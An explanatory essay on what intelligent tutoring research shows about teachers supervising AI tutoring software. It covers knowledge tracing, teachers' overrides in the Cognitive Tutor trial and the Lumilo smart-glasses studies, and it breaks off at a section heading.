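# What intelligent tutoring research shows about keeping teachers in charge of AI

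## Tutoring software in classrooms and the forms a teacher's control can take

An intelligent tutoring system is software that guides a student step by step through problems and adapts to an estimate of what the student knows. Researchers began building these systems in the late 1960s, and some schools have used them in ordinary lessons since the 1980s, most often for mathematics. The software makes many small decisions about each student, such as whether a line of algebra is right, when to offer a hint, and whether the student may go on to the next topic. A teacher is normally in the room and can help the student, contradict the software or ignore it.

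Classrooms that use tutoring software provide a long record of people supervising an AI system. To be in charge of the software, a teacher needs to be able to see what it and the students are doing, decide what happens next, overrule the software's decisions, and configure it before the lesson. A teacher can have some of these powers without the others. For example, a teacher may receive a detailed report every morning but have no way to change what the software assigns that afternoon.

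### Steps, hints and the estimate of knowledge

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes these programs as two loops. The inner loop runs once for each step of a problem. A student solving 3x + 5 = 20 might type 3x = 15 as one step and x = 5 as the next. Many systems give feedback on each step immediately. Andes, a physics tutor, turns correct steps green and incorrect ones red. It gives hints only on request, while the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a program for high-school classes, also gives one after two wrong steps in a row. Students can still avoid thinking, and some guess rapidly until the software accepts an answer, which is one form of what researchers call gaming the system.

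The outer loop runs once for each problem and picks the next one. Andes leaves that choice to the student, partly because instructors like to set their own homework. Other systems apply a mastery rule, which lets a student move on only when the software's estimate of a skill passes a set threshold. The estimate can be crude. *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans* (Baker, 2016) describes ASSISTments, then one of the most widely used systems, as requiring three right answers in a row.

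A more elaborate method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced and which a teaching page, *KT Learning Lab 1*, ranks as still the most widely used of its kind at scale. It assumes that a student either has learned a skill or has not. The software cannot observe which, so it keeps a probability, P, and revises it after every answer. Each skill has four numbers: the starting value of P; the chance of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a student who has the skill; the chance that a student without the skill guesses right; and a learning rate, the chance that a student who lacked the skill picks it up while working on the problem. The update has two stages. The first weighs the answer as evidence:

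- after a correct answer, P′ = P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]
- after a wrong answer, P′ = P × slip ÷ [P × slip + (1 − P) × (1 − guess)]

The second allows for learning: new P = P′ + (1 − P′) × learning rate.

Suppose P, the estimated chance that a student has a skill, starts at 0.4, with a slip chance of 0.1, a guess chance of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, and the student answers correctly. The chance that the student has the skill and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance that the student lacks it and guesses right is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The correct answer therefore raises P to 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75, and the learning rate adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, which gives 0.775. A second correct answer raises P to about 0.945, and a third raises it to about 0.989. If the threshold is 0.95, the student moves on after the third correct answer.

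With these numbers, a student who makes no mistakes needs three right answers, exactly as in ASSISTments. The two rules differ after a mistake. A wrong answer on the third problem lowers P from 0.945 to about 0.716. Two more correct answers then raise it past the threshold, whereas ASSISTments would require three. The formula allows for slips in general but cannot distinguish a misread minus sign from a real misunderstanding. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, it also counts only the first attempt at each problem and usually treats a request for help as a wrong answer. A cautious student who asks for a hint she does not need therefore gets the same estimate as one who is lost, though a teacher beside her might be able to tell the difference.

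The choice of the four numbers also matters, and *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* used mathematical analysis to find the range within which the model works as intended. Baker points out that knowledge tracing estimates can predict students' later test scores in software without a mastery rule, but lose that ability once the software uses them to decide who moves on.

### What the teacher does meanwhile

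Janet Schofield's research at the University of Pittsburgh provides the closest early observation of such lessons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Schofield, Evans-Rhodes and Huber, 1989) reports on two geometry teachers in a large urban high school between 1985 and 1987, whose classes used a software tutor for writing proofs. The researchers watched the tutor in use for roughly 100 hours and spent over 100 more in classes without it.

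Without the software, teachers called disproportionately on the stronger students, which saved time and spared the weaker ones from making mistakes in public. With it, the slower students often got more attention than the quicker ones. One of the two teachers, given the pseudonym Mr. Adams, told the interviewer that the computer "frees you up for individualized attention" because the rest of the class had something constructive to do. Students at their own screens often did not notice whom the teacher was helping, so the help embarrassed nobody. A later article by Schofield, Eurich-Fulcer and Britt (1994) came to the same view, which Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2019), in *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity*, summarise as the idea that a key benefit of the tutor may be giving teachers time for individual help. The students tended to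 think the teacher's help was better than the software's, and they preferred the software lessons partly because they got more of the teacher's time.

Other changes were less clearly beneficial. Teachers in the computer classes were so busy answering requests for help that they seldom started a conversation with a student, so the students decided who got help. This works badly for students who are stuck but don't ask, or who are content to guess. Mr. Adams began to give marks for effort, although he did not believe in them, because students who worked at different speeds no longer had a common standard to meet. The head of the mathematics department told the researchers that he could not evaluate these teachers very well because their lessons ran so differently from ordinary ones.

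This evidence comes from two teachers in one school, and it describes where attention went but does not measure its effects. Some of the enthusiasm must have come from novelty. Schofield and colleagues record a near fist fight over access to a machine, and Baker remarks that this level of engagement does not seem common in American classrooms today.

A small trial also suggests that the teacher matters. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reports a preliminary evaluation of a newer geometry tutor. Students who used the tutor with a teacher who belonged to the project averaged just over five correct proofs out of eight. The same teacher's students without the tutor averaged just over three, as did other teachers' students with or without it. Scores were higher only when the tutor and the project teacher were combined. With a single project teacher, the trial cannot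 show why the combination worked, but Anderson and colleagues add that later research suggested teachers take about a year to become comfortable with the tutor, and that students of teachers in their second year with it do show gains.

Teachers also have to learn orchestration, the real-time management of a class in which students work on different things at once. A geometry teacher without computers usually keeps everybody on one problem until most of the class understands it. A mastery rule deliberately lets students progress at different rates, and many teachers did not want it. Anderson and colleagues mention in a footnote that public-school teachers had been unwilling to let students progress at their own rate, and that teachers in Pittsburgh had only recently accepted it. VanLehn describes a common mistake in which developers build an elaborate outer loop, then discover that instructors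 cannot use it because they must keep a class together. Even where schools adopted the rule, some teachers moved students on before the software would have.

### Why leave the judgement to people

Baker argues for accepting that resistance rather than trying to engineer it away. Laboratories had built tutors that responded when students were bored or gamed the system, but the tutors in wide use remained simple. Baker proposed keeping them simple and using software to find patterns in the data and report them to a teacher or designer, who would then act on them.

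His reasons concern what happens when an automatic response is wrong. No predictive model is perfect, and a program has little ability to recognise that its model has failed in an unusual case, or that the student has started to cry. Students also adapt faster than software does. An encouraging message may no longer work the twelfth time a student sees it, and students who want to game the system find ways around a feature meant to stop them. A person with the right information can try something else when a response isn't working.

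Baker offers this as a hypothesis, and the article reports no experiment comparing informed teachers with automatic responses. He also acknowledges the main difficulty, that teachers differ in skill and all make mistakes. Giving teachers the decision improves it only if they have what they need to make it well.

### Five forms of control

Keeping a teacher in charge of tutoring software requires different things depending on when the teacher acts. The teacher can act before the software does anything, before its output reaches the student, while the student is working, when a decision is made, or after the lesson.

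| Form of control | In a classroom | What it asks of the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring beforehand | On Sunday evening a teacher turns off the units that the class has not reached. | Authority over the settings, and the skill to foresee their effects |
| Approving each output | A tutor reads the reply that an AI has drafted, changes a sentence and sends it. | Time for every message, and the skill to catch a plausible mistake |
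| Watching and stepping in | A teacher notices that a student has missed the same step four times and walks over. | Information during the lesson, and time to act on it |
| Overriding a decision | The software holds a student on fractions; the teacher moves her to the next unit. | Authority to change the software's decision, and information good enough to justify it |
| Reviewing afterwards | Before class a teacher reads last night's homework results and changes the lesson plan. | Time outside the lesson, and the skill to turn a report into a plan |

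Configuring a tutor involves judgement, including about which answers count as correct. For Sherlock, a tutor for repairing aircraft electronics, instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which repair steps were correct because the bases placed different values on time and the cost of parts. VanLehn concludes that "incorrect" always means incorrect for some teaching purpose, and that course instructors should help to define it. Teachers may also not use the control they have. Physics instructors who taught with Andes found it simpler to email students the homework list than to reconfigure the program.

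The tightest check is to have a person approve each message before it reaches the student. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in which tutors supervised a Google model this way. One tutor recalled overriding the model when students grew frustrated and lost interest in the question. Tutors interviewed for *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), a study of software that suggests replies to a human tutor, said the suggestions sometimes did not suit the student's grade level. To catch either problem, a person needs to know roughly what the student can follow and have time to read the messages. A teacher circulating among thirty students does not have time to read all their conversations.

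A teacher who monitors students' work in tutoring software depends on what the software shows. Baker describes teachers using Reasoning Mind, a mathematics program whose live reports show when a student is struggling with a particular concept. The estimate used in the mastery rule may be less helpful. Holstein and colleagues designed a pair of smart glasses with teachers, some of whom said that mastery percentages gave them less to act on than a view of the student's reasoning would.

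An override can help the software's developers as well as the student. Baker suggests that a teacher who declines to act on a prediction may have recognised a special case that the model cannot detect, and that developers could retrain the model on such cases. The record of overrides would also include teachers' mistakes, so somebody would have to find out how the students fared.

Reviewing afterwards demands the least attention from a teacher during the lesson, and teachers who use ASSISTments often rework a lecture around the previous night's errors. But it comes too late to stop a student from reading a wrong hint. More reporting also does not always give teachers more control. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), a position paper from the field of AI in education, lists flooding teachers with data and displacing their judgement among the ways AI can undermine them.

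### Tutors that write their own replies

In older tutoring systems, developers write the hints or the rules that generate them, which settles most of what a student can read before any student reads it. A tutor built on a large language model writes its replies during the conversation, so nobody can read all the possible replies in advance. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier system, AutoTutor, could also hold a dialogue, but such systems typically replied by rule and within a limited scope. A language model can follow a student almost anywhere, but it can also invent facts or help so much that the student stops thinking. If its hints are written in advance, they can be checked before students see them. In one project that Vanacore and colleagues review, experts read the hints that GPT-3.5 had produced and rejected between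 25% and 47% of them, depending on the topic. In another, GPT-4 checked its own hints and found 14% inaccurate or wrong for the grade, and human reviewers found no further errors. Those models are several generations old and the rates are surely out of date, but the method depends on having a finished set of hints to check. When the model writes replies during a conversation, somebody can approve each one while the student waits, read it later, or set the limits within which the model writes.

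The change also affects what a teacher can see. Vanacore and colleagues find that language-model tutors so far struggle to infer what a student knows, and they recommend keeping knowledge tracing to do this. In their design, knowledge tracing estimates whether an error was a slip or a gap in knowledge, and the language model then words a light prompt or a fuller explanation to match. A teacher could still examine the explicit estimate and teaching rules, even though the tutor's wording varies. The design would not give teachers control over general-purpose chatbots, which, as *AIED's Unfinished Mission* observes, students can use anonymously and outside any designed learning environment, where a teacher can't change the settings or read a record of the work.

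## Cognitive Tutor: teachers who moved students on before the software would

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I is a commercial descendant of the algebra tutor that Anderson and colleagues built. It applies a mastery rule, but teachers can override the rule by moving a student to another part of the course at any time, whatever the software's estimate of the student's skills. A large randomised trial of the course kept the software's logs, so researchers have been able to count how often teachers did this and estimate what happened to the students they moved.

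### The trial

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran the trial with a grant of nearly $6 million from the US Department of Education and published the main results in 2014. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) reports that 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states took part, with nearly 18,700 high-school and 6,800 middle-school students. The researchers matched similar schools, then randomly assigned some to adopt the course and the rest to keep their existing algebra lessons. Each school stayed in the trial for two years, with a new group of students in the second.

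The publisher, Carnegie Learning, recommends two days a week on the software and three days of teacher-led lessons. Teachers had four days of training and no more support than any school that buys the course gets, so the logs come from fairly ordinary use.

*The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Sales and Pane, 2017) reports the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. In the first year, high-school students with the tutor scored 0.10 SD below the comparison group, with a 95% margin of error of ±0.2. In the second year, they scored 0.22 SD above it, with the same margin. An effect of about 0.2 would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th, according to *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary by the funder, the Institute of Education Sciences. The middle-school estimates, −0.03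 and 0.19, were not distinguishable from zero.

Carnegie Learning advertised the second-year result as a doubling of algebra learning. The education researcher Justin Reich explained that students typically gained only about 0.21 SD between the tests at the start and end of the year, so an extra 0.21 doubles the gain. In *The Headlines Versus The Study in Blended Algebra Program*, Reich (2013) called the findings mixed but encouraging, which seems right. The high-school result is also statistically fragile. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), a government review of the evidence, reports a p-value of 0.04, but the result was no longer significant after the reviewers corrected for the trial's testing two years separately.

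Teachers' growing experience with the course does not seem to explain why it did better in the second year. Although Anderson and colleagues had earlier reported that teachers need about a year to learn, the RAND team found no difference between returning teachers and those who were new to the course in the second year. John Pane, who led the trial, and Steve Ritter of Carnegie Learning guessed in KQED's *New Research Asks* that teachers adapted the course in the second year and helped newcomers along. Pane also said that the trial could not separate the software's contribution from that of the changed classroom teaching.

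### Four ways out of a section

The software divides algebra into units, and units into sections, each with its own set of skills. Israni and colleagues examined the logs of 4,460 students in the 18 high schools with the most complete records. A student's work on a section could end in four ways:

- Mastery. The software's estimate of every skill in the section passes the threshold, and the student goes on.
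- Promotion. The student works the maximum number of problems without mastering the skills, and the software sends her on anyway. The cap exists to stop unproductive struggle, the repeated practice of a skill without mastering it, which researchers also call wheel-spinning.
- Reassignment. The teacher takes the student out of the section before either of these happens and puts her in another.
- Stopping partway. The school year ends, or the student gives up the software for some other reason.

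| How work on the section ended | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | 113,374 (84.7%) | 79,874 (80.8%) |
| Promotion by the software | 17,561 (13.1%) | 14,477 (14.7%) |
| Reassignment by the teacher | 1,082 (0.8%) | 2,042 (2.1%) |
| Student stopped partway | 1,796 (1.3%) | 2,412 (2.4%) |
| All sections | 133,813 | 98,805 |

Over the two years, the software moved students on without mastery about ten times as often as teachers did, so the cap is the main concern for anyone worried about this.

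Still, each student worked through dozens of sections, so these small percentages added up to about one reassignment per student on average in the second year, compared with fewer than one for every two students in the first. Texas accounted for almost two thirds of the increase. There, the share of sections ending in reassignment rose from about 3% to about 14%, and the share ending in mastery fell from 84% to 59%. In the other states combined, the share ending in reassignment roughly doubled, but only from 0.4% to 0.9%.

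Schools departed from the standard course in other ways too. In the second year several of them, mostly in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan, asked Carnegie Learning for customised versions with some units dropped or reordered, usually to fit state standards or test dates. Teachers and administrators evidently preferred some units to others, since more second-year students worked on linear equations with variables on both sides than on any of the six units that come before it in the standard order. Median time on the software fell from 33 hours per student to 24, although the median number of units each student worked on rose from nine to ten.

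In the year when the course had its larger effect, students used the software less, followed the designers' sequence less closely and left more sections without mastering them. This is weak evidence against the idea that the course works only when schools follow it exactly. It doesn't show that flexibility made the course work, or that teachers' judgment was better than the mastery rule, because a good deal changed at once between the two years. The margins of error around the two effects also overlap, so chance may account for part of the difference.

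### When teachers stepped in

Most of the reassignments in this trial do not look like the override people usually imagine, in which a teacher looks at one student and disagrees with the software.

Israni and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the variation in reassignment among states, schools, classrooms, students and units of the course. Schools accounted for the largest share, 30% in the first year and 43% in the second. States accounted for about 20% and units for about 15%, while classrooms within the same school accounted for only 6% or 7% and students for 3% or less. In Kentucky in the second year, however, half of the variation was between classrooms. The student figure captures only a lasting tendency for teachers to move the same student, so it would miss a teacher's response to a student's bad week. Israni and colleagues still conclude that school or state policies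 largely determined how teachers used the control, even though only teachers could operate it.

The logs give dates and destinations but no reasons, so the researchers had to infer teachers' motives from what the rest of the class was doing. Three habits turned up, mostly in different places and years:

- Some teachers moved students who had fallen behind. In about 40% of reassignments, at least three quarters of the classmates had already left the section through mastery or promotion.
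- Some moved many students out of a section on the same day, a practice that grew sharply in Texas in the second year.
- Some cleared nearly everybody out of particular sections. In Michigan in the second year, 65% of reassignments were from sections that at least three quarters of the classmates had skipped or would also be moved out of.

The timing of the reassignments is consistent with these motives. Over the whole sample, they were more common after Christmas, when state exams were approaching. Most of Kentucky's came in May. Most of Michigan's in the second year came in September and October, which looks more like planning ahead than helping students who were stuck.

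Where teachers moved students also differed between the two years. In the first year, 52% of moves took a student to the next unit, as one would expect if teachers were moving along students who had fallen behind, but only 24% did in the second. All 62 first-year students whom teachers took out of a unit on quadratic models and area went to the unit on exponents. In the second year, most students whom teachers moved out of a probability section went to another section of the same unit, and all of them came from its first three sections. Israni and colleagues suspect that something was wrong with those sections. If so, the teachers had found a fault in the software that the mastery rule could not detect.

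### Did the moves hurt students?

Teachers did not move students at random, so the main trial's randomisation does not protect this comparison from bias. Israni and colleagues compared students whom the teacher had moved at least once with classmates whom the teacher had never moved. They adjusted for test score at the start of the year, race, sex, grade, special-education and gifted status, English as a second language, and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches.

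Students whose teachers moved them on early scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final test, with a margin of error of 0.06. That gap is about three quarters of the course's second-year benefit. It was nearly the same, 0.14, without adjusting for students' backgrounds.

The harm did not grow with the number of moves, however. Students whom teachers had moved once scored 0.15 SD lower, those moved twice 0.16 lower, three times 0.08 lower, and four or more times 0.14 lower. If missing the rest of one section lowers scores, missing the rest of four should lower them more. The flat pattern fits better with the possibility that students who were moved at all differed from those who weren't. But few students were moved more than twice, so the estimates for three or more moves are rough. The margin of error is 0.15 for three moves and 0.17 for four or more, so both ranges include no harm.

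The students whom teachers moved on may have differed from their classmates in ways the adjustments miss, because these include nothing on attendance, effort or pace through the software during the year. For example, a student who misses three weeks of school may fall behind, so her teacher moves her up to join the class, and she then does badly on the final test because of the weeks she missed. Israni and colleagues therefore calculated how much a missing factor of this kind could distort their estimate, using the factors they had measured for comparison. The starting test was the strongest of these. If the missing factor predicted both the teacher's moves and the final score as well as the starting test did, the margin of error would widen from 0.06 to 0.14, and the plausible range would run from −0.29 to −0.01. For the range to include zero, the missing factor would have to be slightly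 stronger than the starting test. A factor about as strong as the next-best predictors would widen the margin to only 0.07.

This is decent protection, but not proof. Some other factor could easily predict a teacher's moves better than the starting test in August, because a teacher who moves students who have fallen behind is reacting to how far behind they are now. It is harder to think of a factor that also tells us as much about the final score as the starting test does, over and above that test. Being moved on probably caused some of the 0.15 loss, but probably not all of it.

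The effect also varied widely between classrooms. When the researchers estimated it separately for each classroom, the standard deviation was 0.18, larger than the size of the average effect. The effect was negative in most classrooms and positive in some, about one in five if the effects follow a bell curve. The analysis does not identify what the teachers in those classrooms did differently. Sales and Pane later wrote a paper on the subject, *The effect of teachers reassigning students to new Cognitive Tutor sections*, which Rafferty, Whitehill and colleagues (2020) list among the nominees for best paper in *Proceedings of the 13th International Conference on Educational Data Mining*.

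### What the test scores leave out

One could accept the estimate and still think that many of the moves were right. A teacher has to teach one lesson to the whole class three days a week. If a few students are five units behind on the software, the lessons no longer match their software work, and moving them up may be the only way to help them follow the next lesson. The exam calendar also limits how long teachers can wait, because students who never reach a topic on the state test are certain to lose those marks.

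Comparing classmates is a poor way to test this defence. Classes where the teacher moved everybody contribute nothing to the estimate, because they have no unmoved students to compare. Where a teacher moved a few students to keep the class together, any benefit to the whole class raises the scores of moved and unmoved students alike, so it does not show up in the comparison. The class could do better overall because of the moves even if the moved students scored below their classmates. The final test was also limited to 32 multiple-choice questions on algebra content chosen for the trial, and a teacher preparing students for a state exam may have had other goals.

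The logs show that some teachers were trying to keep classes together or cover particular topics, but nobody has measured whether they succeeded. In most classrooms, a student whom the teacher moves on early probably learns a little less algebra than a similar classmate who isn't moved on. Whether the class gains enough to make up for that is unknown.

### Students whom the software promoted

If leaving a section without mastering it is harmful, students whom the software often promotes should benefit less from the tutor. Sales and Pane tested this with the second-year high-school data and found signs that these students benefited more.

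Students who often run out of problems tend to be weaker at algebra, so comparing them with the average student in a school without the tutor would make the tutor look bad. A fair comparison is with students in the other schools who *would* have run out of problems if they had had the software. Schools were assigned the tutor at random, so each group should have about as many of these students, but there are no logs to identify the ones in schools without it.

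The method that Sales and Pane used is called principal stratification, and it deals with the missing information by prediction. It treats the tendency to master sections as a trait that every student had before the trial began, whether or not the student ever saw the software. The steps are:

1. Estimate the trait for students who used the tutor, from their logs. The raw share of sections mastered would mislead, because some students worked harder sections than others. Sales and Pane borrowed a model from exam scoring in which the chance of mastery depends on the student's tendency minus the section's difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is 50%, and when the tendency is one unit higher it is about 73%.
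2. Work out how the trait relates to starting scores and background among these students.
3. Use that relation to predict the trait for students in the comparison schools, allowing for the uncertainty in each prediction.
4. Compare final scores between tutor and comparison students with similar values of the trait, and see whether the gap changes as the trait rises.

The analysis covered 5,308 students and 86,677 sections, of which students mastered 82%. The gap tended to be larger for students who mastered fewer sections, so the tutor may have been most helpful to the students it most often promoted without mastery.

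The result is tentative. Starting scores, background and state together explained only about 39% of the variation in the trait, so the predictions for comparison students are rough. In a simpler version of the model, which Sales and Pane thought flawed, the interval for the difference included zero. Students who were often promoted also tended to have lower starting scores, and more of them were in special education. The tutor may suit weaker students better than an ordinary algebra class does, and might suit them better still if it never promoted anyone, but Sales and Pane say they cannot tell whether this is the explanation.

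This does not show that teachers were right to override the software, because Sales and Pane left out every section that a teacher had cut short. They compared students who had the tutor with students who did not, while Israni and colleagues compared students who all had it. Both findings can be true, since a struggling student may gain a lot from the tutor and lose some of that gain when the teacher moves her on early. The two exits also differ in practice, because the software promotes a student only after she has worked every problem it allows, whereas a teacher can move her on after three.

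### What the right to override secured

In this trial, the override let teachers act on goals that the software's mastery rule could not account for, such as preparing for a state exam in April or having the whole class ready to discuss the same topic on Wednesday. VanLehn's warning about software that instructors cannot use suggests that some schools would have dropped a tutor that teachers could not override. The override also let teachers move students past a badly made section without waiting for the publisher to fix it.

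It did not make the resulting decisions good. The same button seems to have helped students in some classrooms and hurt them in more, and teachers had no way to find out which was happening in theirs. It also did not guarantee that the judgement was the teacher's own, since so much depended on the school.

Teachers can also override only the decisions they notice. The software promoted students about 32,000 times in these schools without needing a teacher's approval. Teachers could send a promoted student back for more practice, but moves to an earlier unit made up just 2% of reassignments in the first year and 8% in the second. They used reassignment almost entirely to speed students up or redirect them. If the software had required a teacher's approval for each promotion, someone would have had the chance each time to decide whether the student needed more practice, but would also have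 had to review several promotions per student per year.

For developers to learn from teachers' overrides, as Baker hoped, the software would also have needed a box where teachers could give their reasons. If each of the 3,124 reassignments had come with a note such as "absent for three weeks", "exam in April" or "this section is broken", researchers could have compared similar cases, and Carnegie Learning could have examined the probability unit.

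## Lumilo: the signals teachers asked for and what they did with them

The teachers who overrode Cognitive Tutor could not find out whether moving a student on was helping her. Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives teachers more information about their students during the lesson. A teacher looking through the glasses sees a symbol above each student's head, which changes with what the student is doing in the tutoring software. The glasses are a Microsoft HoloLens headset, and the studies so far have paired them with Lynnette, the university's tutor for solving linear equations.

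Lumilo only adds to what a teacher can see. The teachers its designers consulted had also asked for control of the software, but the designers decided early on to leave that for later.

### What teachers asked for

Holstein and colleagues began with ten middle-school mathematics teachers from five schools, who had all used adaptive software with their classes. The researchers worried that if they asked about "analytics", teachers would only suggest what they thought was technically possible, so they asked five of the teachers which superpowers they would like to have in class. Each teacher wrote ideas on cards and ranked them, then added to the ranking any cards from earlier teachers that they also wanted.

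All five teachers wanted to see the reasoning that took a student from one line of algebra to the next, so they could correct a mistake as it happened without stopping the student to ask for an explanation. They also wanted to know who was truly stuck. The teachers said that students often raised their hands when they didn't need help, and that those who needed it most were the least likely to raise them. Schofield's team had noticed the same problem thirty years earlier.

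All five also wanted to know which students were almost there and needed only a nudge. One teacher hesitated over this card because those students would probably get there without him. He kept it because he would find it demotivating to spend all his time with struggling students. A teacher might reasonably ignore a display that ranked students purely by need, since it wouldn't account for the teacher's own motivation.

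The researchers then interviewed all ten teachers about recent lessons. Some of the teachers' requests were for control over the software, not just information from it. They wanted to adapt it, for example when it would not accept the mathematical notation they taught, and to override it. Some wanted to freeze every screen while they explained something to the whole class. Others wanted to put the same quiz problem on every screen to check whether the explanation had worked.

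Teachers complained that their existing reports were full of things they already knew. One described a student who would progress more slowly "only because she's so deliberate". This teacher wanted to hear about students only when they departed from the teacher's expectations, which software can't easily learn.

When the researchers showed teachers mock-ups of a display, the teachers asked to see the student work behind each inference. If the software judged that a student was struggling with a skill, they wanted to see her recent errors on that skill next to the judgement. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) reports that in later use, teachers often used these examples to second-guess the software and look for a deeper cause. This request probably matters most for oversight, because a teacher who can see the errors has some evidence for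 disagreeing with the software, rather than just a label to believe or ignore.

### What they turned down

The researchers also showed five of the teachers eleven storyboards of imagined classrooms to find out what they would not accept. The teachers had asked for help dividing their time, but they consistently rejected a system that would nudge them to leave a student who was doing well for one who needed them more. "I don't need that", one teacher said of being reminded to move on. They liked a display that showed who might need help and left the choice to them. Both designs could use the same information, but the nudge would have followed a preset rule for weighing a struggling student against one who was almost there.

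Teachers may overrate their own judgement here. Holstein and colleagues cite their earlier classroom research, which suggested that teachers' sense of who most needs help can be limited. The storyboards are therefore much better evidence of what teachers will tolerate than of what would help students.

The teachers' objection to advice softened in later sessions with a working prototype, when they consistently said that more explicit recommendations would be useful, both on whom to help and on how. One suggested "conversation starters", such as a question to ask a student that would not give too much away. Perhaps teachers welcome advice more when they face several stuck students than when they are looking at a storyboard. Holstein and colleagues still thought that such recommendations would need great care to respect teachers' autonomy.

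Teachers changed their minds in the opposite direction about careless errors. Four of the five had listed knowing who was making them as one of the superpowers they wanted. In the next round, a mock-up placed labels over students' heads, including one for frequent careless errors. Every teacher who tried it was strongly uncomfortable with a computer judging a student's motivation, though there were only three such sessions. Still, a designer who relied only on the wish list would have built a feature that these teachers disliked.

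### From clicks to a symbol

The finished glasses show one simple symbol per student, because teachers feared having too much to read. Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues, in *Teacher Noticing and Student Learning in Human-AI Partnered Classrooms*, list the indicators behind the symbols, each of which the software computes from a student's actions:

| Indicator | What the student has been doing |
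|---|---|
| Idle | Nothing in the software for a while |
| Rapid attempts | Entering answers in quick succession |
| Hint abuse | Clicking through hints quickly instead of thinking |
| Hint avoidance | Going without hints that would probably help |
| Many errors after hints | Asking for help and still getting steps wrong |
| Low or high error rate | Doing notably well or badly on recent steps |
| Unproductive persistence | Practising a skill without getting closer to mastering it |

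Some of these rules are simple. The Hechinger Report, a non-profit education news outlet, describes a "Zzz" that appears after two minutes without work. Other rules combine several signs. The "struggling" symbol at first appeared when a student's recent error rate passed a threshold. After trials with teachers, the researchers widened it to include students who avoided hints and students who used hints well but were still stuck. The symbol is a question mark that glows brighter the longer the student stays stuck.

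The researchers set the thresholds with teachers by replaying recorded lessons. Teachers compared each alert with what was on the student's screen and pointed out where a detector was too sensitive, not sensitive enough, or missing something important. The researchers changed the settings between sessions and sometimes during them. By the last two of five sessions, teachers seldom disagreed with the alerts. This is reassuring for those teachers and recorded classes, but an ordinary school would not have a researcher to adjust the detectors.

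A teacher who wants more detail than the symbol gives can tap in mid-air to open a "deep-dive" screen. It shows the skills the student is struggling with, examples of recent errors, and a live view of the student's work. Teachers valued the live view because students behave differently when a teacher walks up to them. Only the teacher sees any of this. Teachers in the design sessions said the signals they found most useful were the ones they would least want to share with students, because middle-school students worry a lot about looking stupid.

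### Too many alerts, and alerts that nobody can explain

Seeing more students struggle also made teachers more aware of how few they could help. Choosing among many students who needed help on different topics made them anxious. They proposed alert thresholds that a teacher could change during a lesson. One teacher said of the number of alerts in different classes, "I'd want to be able to control that."

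This would make the display manageable by hiding some students who need help. Teachers would raise the threshold most in the classes with the most struggling students, so a student who would trigger an alert in a calm class could go unnoticed in a chaotic one. That may still be better than a room full of question marks, if the software ranks the worst cases correctly.

At first, teachers preferred simple detectors they could understand. After they had used the prototype, how strongly they preferred these depended on what a detector was for. When an alert was about misuse of the software, they wanted to know exactly which actions had set it off, because they might have to justify it to the student. For alerts about unproductive struggle, they were more open to an algorithm they could not inspect if it would alert them sooner.

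This makes sense given what a teacher does next. A teacher who goes to a student flagged as stuck can usually find out quickly whether the student is, so a false alarm does little harm. Telling a twelve-year-old to stop abusing the hints is an accusation, and the teacher needs grounds for it. But checking on flagged students only catches false alarms. If the detector misses a student who is stuck, no symbol appears, and the teacher spends time on students who have one. A teacher who understood the rule might at least know what kind of student it tends to overlook.

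### A lesson replayed in an empty room

Before taking the glasses into schools, Holstein and colleagues tested where teachers wearing them would spend their time, using a method they call Replay Enactments. Each computer in an empty lab replayed one student's work from a real 40-minute lesson at the original speed. A teacher wearing the glasses walked around the room and acted as if the students were there. The software recorded how many seconds the teacher spent within four feet of each seat. The researchers assigned names and seats at random so that these could not bias where the teacher went.

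Six teachers took part, working with replays of three classes that averaged 15 students. The comparison came from an earlier study of four teachers, whose seven live classes averaged 16 students and used Lynnette without any tool for the teacher. All four teachers had said they tried to spend most of their time with the students they expected to struggle.

The researchers estimated how the number of seconds a teacher spent with a student related to the student's test scores. Negative numbers mean lower-scoring students got more time.

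| | Score before the lessons | Score afterwards, allowing for the earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Live classes, no glasses (4 teachers) | 6.29 | −5.49 |
| Replayed classes, with glasses (6 teachers) | −4.66 (p < 0.05) | −21.19 (p < 0.01) |

Teachers wearing the glasses spent more time with students who had started out weaker, and especially with students who went on to learn least. Without the glasses, neither relation was distinguishable from zero. The coefficients are standardised, so −21.19 seems to mean that if two students had the same starting score, the one who finished a standard deviation lower got about 21 seconds more of the teacher's time. A teacher who divided a 40-minute lesson equally among 15 students would give each 160 seconds, so the shift is noticeable but modest.

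In a live class, a teacher who spots students heading for a bad result and helps them will raise their scores, which hides how well the teacher chose. The replay avoids this problem because teachers couldn't affect the scores. Neither the teachers nor Lumilo had access to the scores, so the indicators did identify students who had learned little.

The comparison with live classes is much weaker. The −5.49 may understate how well those four teachers chose, since their help may have worked. That can't explain the result for starting scores, because help during a lesson can't change the score on a test taken beforehand. But the live teachers also had students raising their hands and competing for attention, while the replay teachers were free to follow the symbols. To separate the effect of the glasses from the effect of the replay, the researchers would have needed teachers to walk around the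 replayed classes without the glasses too. They also timed the visits by hand in one study and by sensor in the other. Holstein and colleagues rightly call the contrast preliminary evidence.

### The classroom experiment

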